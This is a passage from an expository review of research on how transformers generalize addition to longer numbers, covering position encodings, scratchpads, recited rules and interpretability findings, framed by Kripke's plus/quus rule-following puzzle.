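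This refutes the claim that transformers can do nothing but interpolate. It tells us less about the holes, because Gray's training data determine the missing entry and Hu and colleagues' don't. Assuming that 111 gives 0 would lead to wrong predictions about visible cells a step later, but nothing in the rest of the grid contradicts the assumption that 50 + 50 is 90. Gray also trained networks to predict a single step, which removes this indirect evidence. On a more complicated rule with 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, none of the ten runs succeeded, and their accuracy of 63% was about what a network would get by always giving the most common hidden answer. This version is the closest to Leave-Square-Out, where networks also failed.

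Gray's second task is more like 47 + 48, in that the parts are familiar and only their combination is new. A transformer had to identify two operations applied in sequence to whole numbers and write out the calculation. Gray withheld one of the 49 possible pairs of operations at a time, but kept both operations in other pairs. Accuracy on the withheld pair ranged from 9% to 73% and averaged 42%, while the best interpolation method never got above 18%.

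Gray presents these results as a proof of what small transformers can do on artificial tasks, not as evidence that large language models do it. Gray also reports that for two of the eight XOR patterns, the network sometimes failed by settling on a "consistent alternative rule", which sounds very much like quus. It isn't obvious how such a rule could be fully consistent, because the visible cells determine every hidden value. Gray accepts that transformers fail on longer inputs and attributes this to limitations specific to length, such as position encodings.

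## What position encodings add

Gray attributes the failures on longer inputs partly to position encodings. This is fairly easy to test for addition, because a researcher can change the encoding and train a new network on the same sums. With better encodings, the kinds of networks that used to fail at one extra digit can add numbers several times as long as any in their training. People disagree about whether the better encodings removed an obstacle to learning addition or supplied an important part of it.

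### Finding the digits that belong together

To add 268 and 57, a network has to match the 8 with the 7 and the 6 with the 5. With absolute positions, the units digits are in places 3 and 6 of the sequence 268 + 57, but in places 4 and 7 of 1268 + 57 and places 3 and 8 of 268 + 1057. The network has to learn which places go together for every combination of lengths, and short sums contain no examples of the pairings for longer ones.

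Zhou and colleagues expect this matching to be the hard part of generalizing, because the positions of the matching digits change as the numbers get longer, even though adding each column works the same way.

Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to five digits. Networks with absolute position encodings got every five-digit sum right, at best 3.1% of six-digit sums, and no ten-digit sums. To test whether carrying caused the failures, the researchers trained other networks to add each column and ignore the carry, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Those with absolute position encodings still failed on longer numbers. They almost always got the five leftmost digits of the answer right, which were in the positions covered by training.

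*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) finds the same pattern on a task without arithmetic, in which a small transformer copies the token from three places earlier. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, a network with absolute positions copied correctly in the first 16 places but did no better than chance after that, so its accuracy on 48-token sequences was 37%. A network with an encoding based on distance scored 100%.

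But a network can sometimes answer correctly when digits are in unfamiliar positions. When Jelassi and colleagues asked for only the last two digits of a sum, a network with absolute positions got 73.3% of ten-digit problems right, even though those two digits were in positions that had held only padding during training. They conclude that absolute positions work poorly when answers change in length.

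The table shows how the same sum looks under the main remedies. In every case the network still has to learn to add and carry.

| Remedy | 268 + 57 = 325 in this format | Information the network gets | What it has to learn about matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative encoding | 2 6 8 + 5 7 = 3 2 5 | Distance between any two tokens | Which distance connects matching digits |
| No encoding | 2 6 8 + 5 7 = 3 2 5 | Which tokens come earlier | Where each token stands, and which ones match |
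| Reversed digits | 8 6 2 + 7 5 = 5 2 3 | Units digit first | Which digits match |
| Index hints | a8 b6 c2 + a7 b5 = a5 b2 c3 | A letter for each column | To find the same letter and to write the letters |
| Random offsets | 2 6 8 + 5 7 = 3 2 5, numbered from 41, say | Places counted from a changing start | Which places match |
| Abacus | 8 6 2 + 7 5 = 5 2 3, numbered 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 | A number for each column | That equal numbers mark a column |
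| Position coupling | 2 6 8 + 0 5 7 = 5 2 3 0, numbered 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 | A number for each column | That equal numbers mark a column |

### Distances instead of places

Jelassi and colleagues had much better results with relative encodings. Their best networks, again trained on five digits, got 99.9% of 10-digit sums and 98.3% of 15-digit sums right, but only about 21% of 20-digit sums.

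The format of their sums helps explain this. They padded both numbers to a width of 20, so when the numbers have equal length, matching digits are always 21 tokens apart. A network that learns from five-digit sums to look 21 tokens ahead can do the same in the sixth column.

Networks with absolute positions seemed to learn each digit of the answer separately, while those with relative encodings learned the first and last digits early and then all the others at once. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the networks with relative encodings may have learned one procedure that they applied to every column. In one of these networks, almost all the failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in neighbouring columns. Usually only a few digits were wrong, most often the two leading ones.

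Ordinary text has no such padding. Matching digits are six tokens apart when the sum has two five-digit numbers and seven apart when it has two six-digit numbers, so on a longer sum the network has to match digits at a distance it hasn't practised. This may be why rotary encoding (RoPE), the relative encoding in most leading open language models, does badly on longer sums. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) trained networks with RoPE on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the networks failed as soon as the numbers got longer.

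Some researchers leave out the position encoding. A network that writes from left to right can still infer something about position, because each token has access only to the ones before it. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier finding that using no encoding beats several encodings on simple tasks, but in their own tests it did worse than FIRE, a relative encoding that scales distances to the length of the sequence. The method fails in a network with only one layer, which must begin its answers to 268 + 57 and 862 + 75 with the same digit because the two questions contain the same tokens. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a network could get at most 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

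### Digit order, labels and offsets

Writing the digits in reverse puts each carry before the digit that depends on it. Each step then needs only two digits of the question and the previous step's result. Zhou and colleagues found that reversed digits gave better results with every encoding they tried. Accuracy also jumped suddenly during training, rather than improving gradually as it did with the ordinary order.

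Index hints show the network which digits match, which reversal doesn't do. Zhou and colleagues' best networks, which reached 100 digits after training on 40, used hints, reversed digits and FIRE. Without the hints, no encoding they tested worked beyond the training range. But hints double the number of tokens, and the network has to produce them in its answer. Cho and colleagues' networks, trained with hints on up to 30 digits, managed 50 digits at most and failed completely from 70.

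Random offsets address the most obvious weakness of absolute positions, which is that some position vectors get no training. If the numbering starts at 41 in one example and 7 in the next, every vector gets some training. Cho and colleagues found that networks trained this way still couldn't extend addition well to longer sums. So untrained vectors can't be the whole problem, and the network also needs some way to find the matching digits.

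A related method picks position numbers at random from a long range and keeps them in order, so a short sum might use 3, 19 and 54. Zhou and colleagues report that this method greatly improved FIRE and made another relative encoding much worse. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) samples positions that needn't be whole numbers and tests this on seven tasks, including addition.

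### Numbering the columns

The Abacus encoding of McLeish and colleagues gives each digit a position number and restarts the count at each new number. Because they write all numbers with the units first, digits with the same position number have the same place value. During training, the count starts from a random offset between 1 and 100, which is the same for all the numbers in a sum. In tests, it starts from 1. A network can therefore train on position numbers up to about 120 without seeing a number longer than 20 digits.

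A standard transformer with Abacus averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums beyond the training range, with up to 100 digits per number. Adding connections that feed the input into every layer, and running layers more than once, raised the average to 99.1%.

McLeish and colleagues also tested matching digits without adding. They gave networks two strings of binary digits, a longer one that was all 0s and a shorter one with a single 1. The network had to write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same place as in the shorter one. Networks with Abacus handled longer strings much better than networks with FIRE or no encoding. The task involves no carrying, so this result supports their view that matching digits is a difficulty in itself.

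Cho and colleagues independently developed almost the same idea, called position coupling. They reverse only the answer and pad the shorter number with zeros. With one-layer networks, the median run stayed above 95% exact match up to 70 digits after training on 10, up to 135 after training on 20, and up to 200 after training on 30. They couldn't test those networks beyond 200 digits. In another experiment, training on numbers of 1 to 160 digits gave strong results at 500 digits, but training on up to 40 or 80 digits wasn't enough.

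They also looked at how a trained network carries. It had seen sums of up to five digits and was now adding six-digit numbers. One of its two attention heads looked at the two digits in the current column. The other looked one column to the right, at both digits and at the answer digit the network had already written there. In 653 + 49, for example, the tens digits make 9, so the hundreds get a carry only if the tens column received one. The answer's tens digit is 0, not 9, so it must have. In the notation used earlier for the school method,

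$$c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ exactly when } s_i < a_i + b_i$$

This method works however far a carry has travelled, because the answer digit already reflects any carry from the digits to its right. The network attended to the digits this method needs, though attention patterns don't show what it computed from them.

Both encodings were built for sums of two numbers. In a follow-up, Cho and colleagues worked on sums with both more numbers and longer numbers. They gave each digit a second position number showing which number it belonged to, and had the network write out a running total after each addition. After training on at most ten numbers of at most ten digits, the median network got at least 90% of sums right with up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. Networks that wrote the same running totals but used FIRE or no encoding failed completely on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

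### A few long examples

Jelassi and colleagues found that relative encodings weren't enough for multiplication. Networks trained to multiply numbers of up to five digits by three-digit numbers got no answers right when the first number had six digits. The researchers replaced 50 of the 5,000 training examples with multiplications of 35-digit numbers, a method they call priming, and accuracy on new 35-digit problems rose to nearly 100%. Ten examples were enough to extend the network to six digits, but 35 digits required at least 25. Retraining a finished network on long examples took about 1,000 of them, and the network could then no longer solve the short ones.

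Fifty examples are a tiny fraction of the possible 35-digit problems, so the network must have learned most of its multiplication from the short ones. But priming is not length generalization in the strict sense, because the training data include the length being tested.

Priming with 35-digit numbers helped only at 35 digits. With 500 priming examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35, a network scored above 95% at every length. When the examples covered only even lengths, it learned only those lengths. Although every example was correct, the network seems to have learned something like a function that agrees with multiplication on long numbers only when they have an even number of digits, which is about as contrived as quus.

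### Encodings in pretrained models

Most of these results come from small networks that only do arithmetic. A language model needs an encoding that works for text too. McLeish and colleagues got better results on longer sums when they combined Abacus with rotary encoding or FIRE, but they didn't train on any text. Cho and colleagues also trained their network only on arithmetic. They fed coupled position numbers into rotary encoding and extended it from 40 digits to 100 with much better accuracy than before.

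Barman and colleagues tested an Abacus-style encoding in Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned on numbers of up to 20 digits:

| Encoding | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Abacus-style | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The improvement is large, but accuracy still falls much faster than it would if the model made occasional slips at a constant rate per digit. In that case, more than 80% of the 24-digit sums would be correct, even if the sums in the first column averaged only ten digits. It isn't clear how much of the gap between this model and McLeish and colleagues' networks comes from pretraining, because Barman and colleagues also used far fewer examples, 50,000 compared with McLeish and colleagues' 20 million.

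A pretrained model might also pick up some of the missing structure from other tasks. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether length generalization transfers between related tasks, including ordinary addition, addition without carries and marking where the carries fall. It uses networks trained from scratch and saved versions of a language model from different stages of pretraining. If such transfer is common, a model could learn to handle long inputs correctly without a designer numbering the columns.

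### Does the encoding reveal the rule or supply it?

These results bear on the dispute between McLeish and colleagues and Barman and colleagues over Abacus. McLeish and colleagues think that it removes an obstacle, while Barman and colleagues think that it is mostly responsible for extending the short sums to longer ones.

Good evidence supports the obstacle reading. The networks learned to carry from short sums and kept carrying in columns they had never had to fill. Barman and colleagues' own experiment also supports it, because the encoding raised accuracy inside the training range from 76% to 92%. Plus and quus with a 20-digit limit give the same answers in that range, so the encoding can't have raised accuracy there by favouring plus. It must have made the short sums easier to do.

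The networks that fail may still have no general rule to uncover. Jelassi and colleagues' absolute-position networks seemed to learn each digit separately, so they may have learned something like five small adders, one for each column, with no adder for a sixth column.

The case for the other reading is strongest when we look at what random offsets do to the rival functions. Suppose that a network can identify a column only by its position number. To compute $\text{quus}_{20}$, it would have to stop adding normally at position number 21. But with random offsets, number 21 comes up throughout training, attached to digits that the network has to add in the usual way. So this version of quus no longer fits the examples. The designer has shown the network the same short sums again and again with the columns renumbered, which rules out any function that depends on the numbering. (A function that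 goes wrong whenever a number has more than 20 digits, however one numbers them, still fits.)

The designer also determines the length at which the networks stop adding correctly. When McLeish and colleagues varied the largest offset from 25 to 100 and kept training on 20-digit numbers, the networks with larger offsets could add longer numbers. With a largest offset of 101, the last digit of a 21-digit answer can get position number 121, the highest that a 120-digit sum can require. Networks with this setting scored at least 95% on sums of up to 120 digits. McLeish and colleagues say that untrained vectors are unusable, so these networks have something very like a digit limit, and it comes from the largest offset, which has nothing to do with the sums.

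The encodings also help mainly with the kind of extension they were designed for. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, networks with Abacus sorted 69% of the lists correctly and networks with FIRE sorted 55%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, those with Abacus sorted 10% correctly and those with FIRE 21%. Abacus numbers the digits within a number but not the numbers within a list. Cho and colleagues added a second numbering to help networks add more numbers than they had in training.

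According to *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026), one can sometimes calculate from the encoding and the target function alone, without training a network, whether the encoding will let an attention head extend a task. This suits Barman and colleagues' view, because it makes the encoding's fit with the task part of the explanation, and an encoding that fits plus might not fit its rivals. Ben, who wants a network that adds only the last five digits, could give every digit past the fifth the same position number as the plus sign. His five-digit sums would look just like Ann's, but his network might well learn to ignore the extra digits.

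Designers can go much further than numbering columns. *Position as Probability* (2025) reports that Attention Bias Calibration achieved 100% accuracy on 50-digit sums after training on six digits. Cho and colleagues say the method relies on retraining with hand-crafted corrections to the attention scores. It would be odd to say that a network corrected in this way had learned from short sums which positions to attend to.

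The encoding doesn't supply the whole rule, though. If it did, the length of the training sums wouldn't matter much, but networks with position coupling had to train on sums of up to 160 digits to get good results at 500. With the same encoding, deeper networks did slightly worse than shallow ones on long sums. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper networks learn shortcuts that work only in the training range. Relative encodings, which people developed mainly for language, still let Jelassi and colleagues' networks train on five-digit sums and then add 15-digit numbers. Nobody chose those encodings because they favour plus, although the padding that kept matching digits a fixed distance apart did help the networks somewhat.

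The networks seem to learn adding and carrying from the examples, while the encoding makes it natural for them to treat every column alike. The designer's knowing the target isn't a reason to dismiss the result. A child who does her sums on squared paper also gets her columns from a teacher who can add, and we still say that she learned addition, although the sums alone didn't give her the columns.

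## Scratchpads and written rules

A child adding on squared paper writes down her carries so she doesn't have to keep the whole sum in her head. A scratchpad does a similar job for a transformer. Researchers train the network to write out intermediate steps before the answer, and it uses each step to work out the next, so one long calculation becomes a series of short ones. If the network can do one column, and does every column the same way, it should be able to add numbers of any length.

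### One sum in three formats

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums in three formats. With Kripke's 68 + 57, a model that answers directly reads the question and writes 125. A model with a scratchpad writes something like this:

```
68+57, , C:0
6+5, 5, C:1      # added 8+7+0=5
+, 25, C:1       # added 6+5+1=2
+, 125, C:0      # added 0+0+1=1
125
```

Each line contains the digits still to add, the answer so far and the carry, labelled C. The comment on the right gives the column's digits and carry, followed by the last digit of their total.

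In the third format, the prompt includes a short computer program for column addition. The model copies out each line of the program before carrying it out. For the units column, slightly condensed, it writes:

```
digit1=num1.pop()            num1=[6,8] becomes [6], digit1=8
digit2=num2.pop()            num2=[5,7] becomes [5], digit2=7
total=digit1+digit2+carry    total=8+7+0=15
result.insert(0,total%10)    result=[5]
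carry=total//10              carry=1
```

Here "pop" takes the last digit off a list, "%10" keeps the last digit of a total, and "//10" gives the carry. Before each new column, the model also copies the line that checks whether any digits remain. This makes the output much longer. For Llama-2-7B, Hu and colleagues set a limit of 64 tokens for the direct format, 512 for the scratchpad and 4,096 for the recited program.

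### The first scratchpads

Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad method in *Show Your Work* (2021). It helped with tasks such as running short programs and evaluating polynomials, but did little for longer sums. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues report in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) that Nye and colleagues' larger models, trained on numbers of up to 8 digits, could add numbers of up to 9 or 10 digits.

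Anil and colleagues reported a similar result in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022). One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. According to Abbe and colleagues, Anil's team generalized from 8 bits to 20, but only by combining a scratchpad with fine-tuning, worked examples in the prompt and a very large pretrained model. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024), Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues list Anil's paper among several that found no significant gain in length generalization from scratchpad training alone.

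Parity shows why scratchpads should help. Someone who has seen all but one of the bits still can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd. But if the network keeps a running record of whether the count so far is odd, each step needs only that record and the next bit. Abbe and colleagues show that networks learn parity easily this way. The same reasoning applies to addition, where the leading digit may depend on every column but each scratchpad step needs only two digits and a carry.

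That explains why the steps are easy to learn, but not why a network should keep taking them correctly when a sum requires more steps than those in training. Hu and colleagues show two of Llama-2-7B's failures on six-digit sums, one digit longer than its training examples. For 496,943 + 2,382, the model began by adding 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 2. It did the rest correctly and answered 499,326, which is one too high. For 687,042 + 86,208, it added 0 and 2 in the hundreds column, wrote 2, and then wrongly carried a 1, which made its answer 1,000 too high.

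Exact match scores both answers as zero, though most of the working is right. The model fails to find the right digit in the first and fails to work out a carry in an easy column in the second. Two examples can't show whether such errors are slips or bugs, but a scratchpad lets researchers see where the calculation went wrong.

### Reciting the rule

Hu and colleagues compare an ordinary scratchpad to teaching children addition by showing them examples without explaining the reasons for the steps. In "7+6+0=3", for instance, nothing identifies the 0 as the carry from the previous column. They call their alternative, in which the model recites the program, Rule-Following Fine-Tuning.

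After training on numbers of one to five digits, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right with the recited program and less than 40% with the scratchpad. GPT-3.5 got over 95% of twelve-digit sums right after 100 training examples. The recited program also beat the scratchpad on base-9 addition and on joining the last letters of a list of names.

The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence about length generalization than it appears, because the model's experience of addition wasn't limited to five digits. Hu and colleagues mention that it could get 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly, which it can hardly have learned from 100 short sums. Fine-tuning on the recited program may mainly have taught it to apply what it already knew more reliably. With 100 examples, scratchpad training made GPT-3.5 less accurate than training on direct answers did. Hu and colleagues suspect that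 the scratchpad disrupted the model's habit of writing the leading digit first.

With the recited program, the remaining errors were mostly in "pop", where the model sometimes removed two digits instead of one. In another example, the model was adding the tens column of 7,853 and 868,810. It correctly removed the 1 from the end of the second number but recorded the removed digit as 8, so it added 5 and 8 instead of 5 and 1. The remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake, and the model answered 876,733 instead of 876,663.

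This looks like the most convincing case for the execution account, because the model has the right rule at every step and slips in one of the operations. But the slips became much more frequent as the sums got longer. Llama-2-7B got 99.6% of six-digit sums right. At the same error rate per column, it would have got 99.4% of nine-digit sums right. Its actual score implies an error rate per column about fifteen times as high.

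The reason may be that "pop" takes more writing when the list is longer. To remove one digit, the model has to write out the rest of the list again, and a nine-digit list is longer than any it had to copy in training. Adding two digits and a carry, by contrast, is the same task in a sum of any length. So the recited program moves part of the length problem into "pop", which looks like a trivial step.

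Hu and colleagues also removed parts of their format one at a time to see which ones mattered. Taking the program out of the prompt made little difference and sometimes helped. Accuracy fell sharply when the model no longer copied out each line as it worked, or no longer wrote short headings such as "Check Remaining Carry". Apparently the model needed to write down which step it was on beside each calculation, but didn't need the rule in the prompt.

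### Forgetting the earlier steps

A network can also learn to take a certain number of steps instead of learning when to stop. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle in which the network receives 24 points joined by 24 arrows, forming either one circle or two. It has to determine whether one point is connected to another. The scratchpad follows the arrows from the first point until it reaches the second or returns to the start.

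In training, this always took six steps. In the test, it took twelve. The network soon solved the training puzzles perfectly but failed the test. The test questions had the same number of points and arrows as the training questions, so unfamiliar positions in the question can't explain the failure, though positions in the longer scratchpad might have contributed.

Two procedures fit the training puzzles equally well: "follow the arrows until you reach the target or the start" and "follow six arrows and then answer". The second is a quus-like alternative to the first. Abbe and colleagues say that the network had overfitted to the number of steps, but they don't claim it was following the exact six-arrow rule.

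Their remedy is the *inductive scratchpad*. Let $Q$ be the question and $s[i]$ the state after step $i$. Then

$$s[i+1] = g(Q, s[i])$$

where $g$ is the same function at every step. A special marker separates one state from the next. When the network writes a new state, attention can reach only the question and the latest state, and the position numbers restart as though the earlier states had never existed. Training therefore teaches the network a single step, and it takes that step repeatedly until it produces a marker for the end.

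In the arrow puzzle, the state is just the current point. A network given only that point and the question can't easily distinguish six steps from ten, so "follow six arrows and then answer" is no longer an easy rule to learn. With this scratchpad, the network succeeded on the longer paths.

Abbe and colleagues designed two scratchpads for addition. The first puts random spaces between the digits of the question and uses the digits' positions to find each column. With it, networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 18 digits. The second puts random text before each number and shifts the numbers along by one digit at each step. With it, networks trained on up to 4 digits reached 26, although the questions look odd, with 46 + 98 written as something like "fs$46+ih$98". The 18 and 26 are medians over several random seeds.

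The random spaces and text are there because restarting the position numbers helps only with the scratchpad, and the question still gets longer when the numbers being added do. Presumably they give the network practice with digits in places that longer numbers will occupy, much as random offsets do for position encodings.

An earlier scratchpad by Shen and colleagues had a format close to the shifting version but left all earlier states visible. It generalized from 10 digits to only 12 or 13. Abbe and colleagues attribute the difference in results to enforced forgetting, which is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and data.

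### Copying with small changes

Hou and colleagues focus on copying, the operation that caused trouble with "pop". They start from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an endless tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A finite table determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what state the machine enters next. Each step changes at most one cell, so a model can imitate the machine on a scratchpad by writing each line as a copy of the previous one with a small change.

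In their format, the working for 268 + 57 looks like this (on one line, with separators):

```
268+57
26i+5h (1,5)
2g+f (1,25)
c+^ (0,325)
325
```

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the network is adding at that step. So "i" and "h" are 8 and 7, which add up to 15. The brackets contain the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 5. On the next line, those two digits are gone and the marks have moved one place to the left. The sign ^ means a number has no digits left.

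This format wasn't enough by itself. Hou and colleagues combined it with Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding that had worked well for copying long strings in earlier research. It limits some attention heads to the last few tokens and lets the others attend to any token, but without position information. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, a network with 150 million parameters got 98% of 100-digit sums right. Results for longer numbers still varied a good deal between random seeds.

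The method also works beyond addition. With suitable scratchpads, the networks generalized from 50 to 100 digits when multiplying by one-digit or three-digit numbers, with 97% accuracy. They also learned to imitate randomly generated Turing machines, generalizing from 50 input tokens to over 100. These machines don't perform familiar arithmetic, so the networks must have learned something fairly general about applying small changes to a long line of text.

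But the setup probably has its own limit. The network can attend to only the last 500 tokens. To copy a number from the previous line, it has to look back about one line, and a sum of two 250-digit numbers takes up about 500 tokens before the first step. With longer numbers, the digits to be copied would fall outside the window. Defenders of the execution account could then cite a clear obstacle, since the limit would come from the size of the window and not from anything the network had learned about carrying.

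### Learning from its own longer sums

All these methods change what the network writes for each sum. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee and colleagues instead train a network on its own answers to sums slightly longer than those it has mastered, then repeat this step with longer ones. A network that can manage only one extra digit may still learn to do much longer sums if its correct answers become new training data.

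A network that trains on its own answers risks training on its mistakes. Random errors are relatively easy to filter out, because different networks are unlikely to make the same ones, so a researcher could keep only the answers on which several networks agree. This filter would miss a bug that all the networks share. If every network dropped the carry into the sixth column, they would agree on the wrong answers and train on them in the next round. In Kripke's terms, they would be a community that had settled on quus, with no outsider to correct them.

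### A rule supplied in the prompt

The other approaches train the network in the procedure. A person who understands the words can often follow a new procedure without training, and Barman and colleagues tested whether language models can do this with addition. Their prompt defines a rule that keeps track of the two numbers, the carry and the answer so far. Each step adds the carry to the last digits of the two numbers, puts the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and removes the last digit of each number. This repeats until both numbers are zero. The model has to write all four values at every step and finish with the sum.

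The test used 100 pairs of numbers at each length. With the written rule, Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero over the same range. The rule helped Qwen3-32B on long numbers. At 35 digits it scored 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it had to plan and show its own working. The other models almost always did better without the rule.

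Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long free-form reasoning before they answer. Barman and colleagues turned it off, so their results are for models that had to fill in a prescribed record with no extra room for reasoning. The same models might do better with thinking mode on, as it usually is.

In the main results, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums had a correct record. According to an appendix, even lenient marking finds no correct records, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. Across all lengths, only 28 of the model's 594 correct answers matched the number implied by its own last step.

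The sum 55,900 + 40,560 is typical. The model removed the digits from both numbers in the right order, but put a 0 at the front of the answer at every step, so the partial answer grew from 0 to 00000. One step too late, it wrote down a carry of 1, which would make the sum 100,000. It then gave the right answer, 96,460, which it must have found in some other way, because the steps it wrote down don't lead to it.

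Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps, but it got the new carry right in only 49.4%, no better than guessing, and the new answer digit right in 14.2%. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, by contrast, handled the column sums well but sometimes failed to remove the digits properly. Yet a model that gets 90% of five-digit sums right must be able to add two digits in some form. The format may partly explain the errors, because it has no place to write a column's total before the carry and the new digit.

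Qwen3-32B did much better in another of Barman and colleagues' tests, in which they stated a geometrical criterion, such as the condition for three points to lie on a line, and asked the model to apply it. It got 62% of the answers right, nearly all with sound working. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4% right but produced sound working for only 17.6%. A correct answer can therefore be poor evidence that a model followed the stated rule. Qwen3-32B's useless addition records, in turn, don't show that it is unable to follow any stated rule.

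A correct formula also doesn't guarantee correct results. In a third test, models read a word problem, wrote a general formula for it, and then applied the formula to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then got 181 of those 191 answers right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits.

### "Count" and "quount"

Kripke's sceptic answers the appeal to an algorithm by suggesting that "count" may have meant "quount", which gives 5 for large heaps. If someone defined "count" in other words, the sceptic could reinterpret those too, so each rule seems to need another rule for applying it.

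The sceptic could treat Hu and colleagues' program in the same way. One line is an instruction to repeat the steps while either number still has digits. The sceptic could read "while" there as "while, but for at most five columns". Both readings fit the fine-tuning examples for Llama-2-7B, which all had numbers of five digits or fewer. If the program included the comment "and don't stop at five", the sceptic could reinterpret that too.

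A hidden limit of this kind is a practical worry for networks. In the arrow puzzle, for example, the network learned to take six steps but couldn't take twelve, even though its training scratchpads were consistent with a rule that has no such limit.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, once the model had trained on the recited steps, it could do without the written rule, which was a program in the prompt. Perhaps the recited lines work mostly as labels, each triggering the operation that followed it in training. If so, each line causes the next step without the network interpreting the rule, and there is no further rule for the sceptic to ask about. Wittgenstein thought that human rule-following must also end in something like this, and wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* that there is a way of grasping a rule which isn't an interpretation.

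A scratchpad might then stop the regress in a different way, by reducing addition to steps that training can cover completely. There are only two hundred combinations of two digits and an incoming carry. The quus problem depends on sums that nobody has done yet, and no combination is new to a network that has practised all two hundred. (The sceptic about meaning can still question the old cases, as Guardo argues.) GPT-2's triangular holes under a scratchpad fit this account, because many of them involved column steps missing from its training.

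But the table covers only the adding. The network also has to find the next two digits, copy the rest, and stop at the right time. These steps depend on the length of the sum, and the training examples can't cover every length.

In a small experiment, Barman and colleagues trained transformers to read a list of numbers and output, after each one, whether all the numbers so far were positive. The full table for this task has only four cases, since the answer so far is either true or false and the next number is either positive or negative. Some of the networks were trained on a written trace of every step. They handled longer lists than the networks trained only on answers, but they also failed eventually.

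The networks must have practised all four cases thousands of times, so the failure must come from repeating them. Position encoding may again be part of the cause. The networks used an absolute position encoding and trained on lists of up to 40 numbers, whose traces take up about 365 tokens in all. The trace for a list of 100 numbers takes up about 900.

So scratchpads still leave a gap between finite examples and an unlimited rule, but the gap is now in repeating steps rather than in adding. This is progress because many tasks involve repeating steps, and a network could learn to do it from examples other than sums. Hu and colleagues suspect that stronger pretrained models have already done so, which would explain why GPT-3.5 needed so few examples. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on inductive scratchpads might use the same markers to repeat steps in a new task. Neither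 idea rules out a hidden limit, but a model that repeats steps correctly in a thousand other tasks would be unlikely to stop at the sixth column of a sum.

Designers can also have an ordinary computer program handle the repetition, feeding the network one column at a time and passing on the carries. The network then has no information about how long the numbers are, so it can't compute $\text{quus}_{20}$ even if it tends to go wrong at 21 digits. It supplies only the addition table. An inductive scratchpad is a partial version of this, in which the designer hides the earlier steps but the network still has to locate the digits and determine when to stop.

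With the external program, it seems more accurate to say that the whole system adds than that the network does. A person doing a long sum on paper relies on the page to store her digits, but she moves to the next column herself, and Warren's composite dispositions depend on her doing so. If a fault made the program stop after 20 columns, we would look for it in the program, not the network. The sceptic would ask what makes it a fault, as Kripke did about the machine with the slipping gear.

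## How pretrained language models add

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that researchers trained or fine-tuned on sums, so the researchers knew the length of the longest number in the training data. A general language model learns addition while training to predict text, which includes sums of many lengths in price lists, tables, school exercises and computer code. Nobody selected these sums to teach the model addition. The model has no clear training range, so there is no obvious place for a quus-like threshold. Researchers can still look inside the model to find out how it adds.

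### Neurons that respond to patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four language models that do arithmetic. Their main example was Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. They kept both numbers in each problem and the answer within that range, so the model received each number whole and gave its answer in one step, with no digits to line up.

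To find the components that matter, they ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component was helping to produce the answer. The components found this way account for 96% of the model's performance on these problems.

The later stages of the calculation happen mostly in neurons, small units in each layer that become active in response to a pattern and then add to the vector being processed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Many respond to simple patterns, such as the first number being even or lying in a certain range. One neuron became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range a little more probable. For 226 − 68, each active neuron makes the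 numbers that fit its pattern more probable, and 158 ends up the most probable overall. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

They could sort 91% of the important neurons into such types. When they switched off every neuron of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems.

More neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than the ones it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. The failures came from within the range, and no boundary like Kripke's 57 separated them from the correct answers.

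Nikankin and colleagues also studied saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's performance in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, and more of the heuristics found in the fully trained model appeared as training went on. Unlike the small networks that grok modular addition, this model showed no sign of switching from one method to another.

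### Adding on circles

Other researchers have found more order among these neurons. Imagine the whole numbers placed around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that they return to the start after $T$ steps. The number $n$ then stands at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

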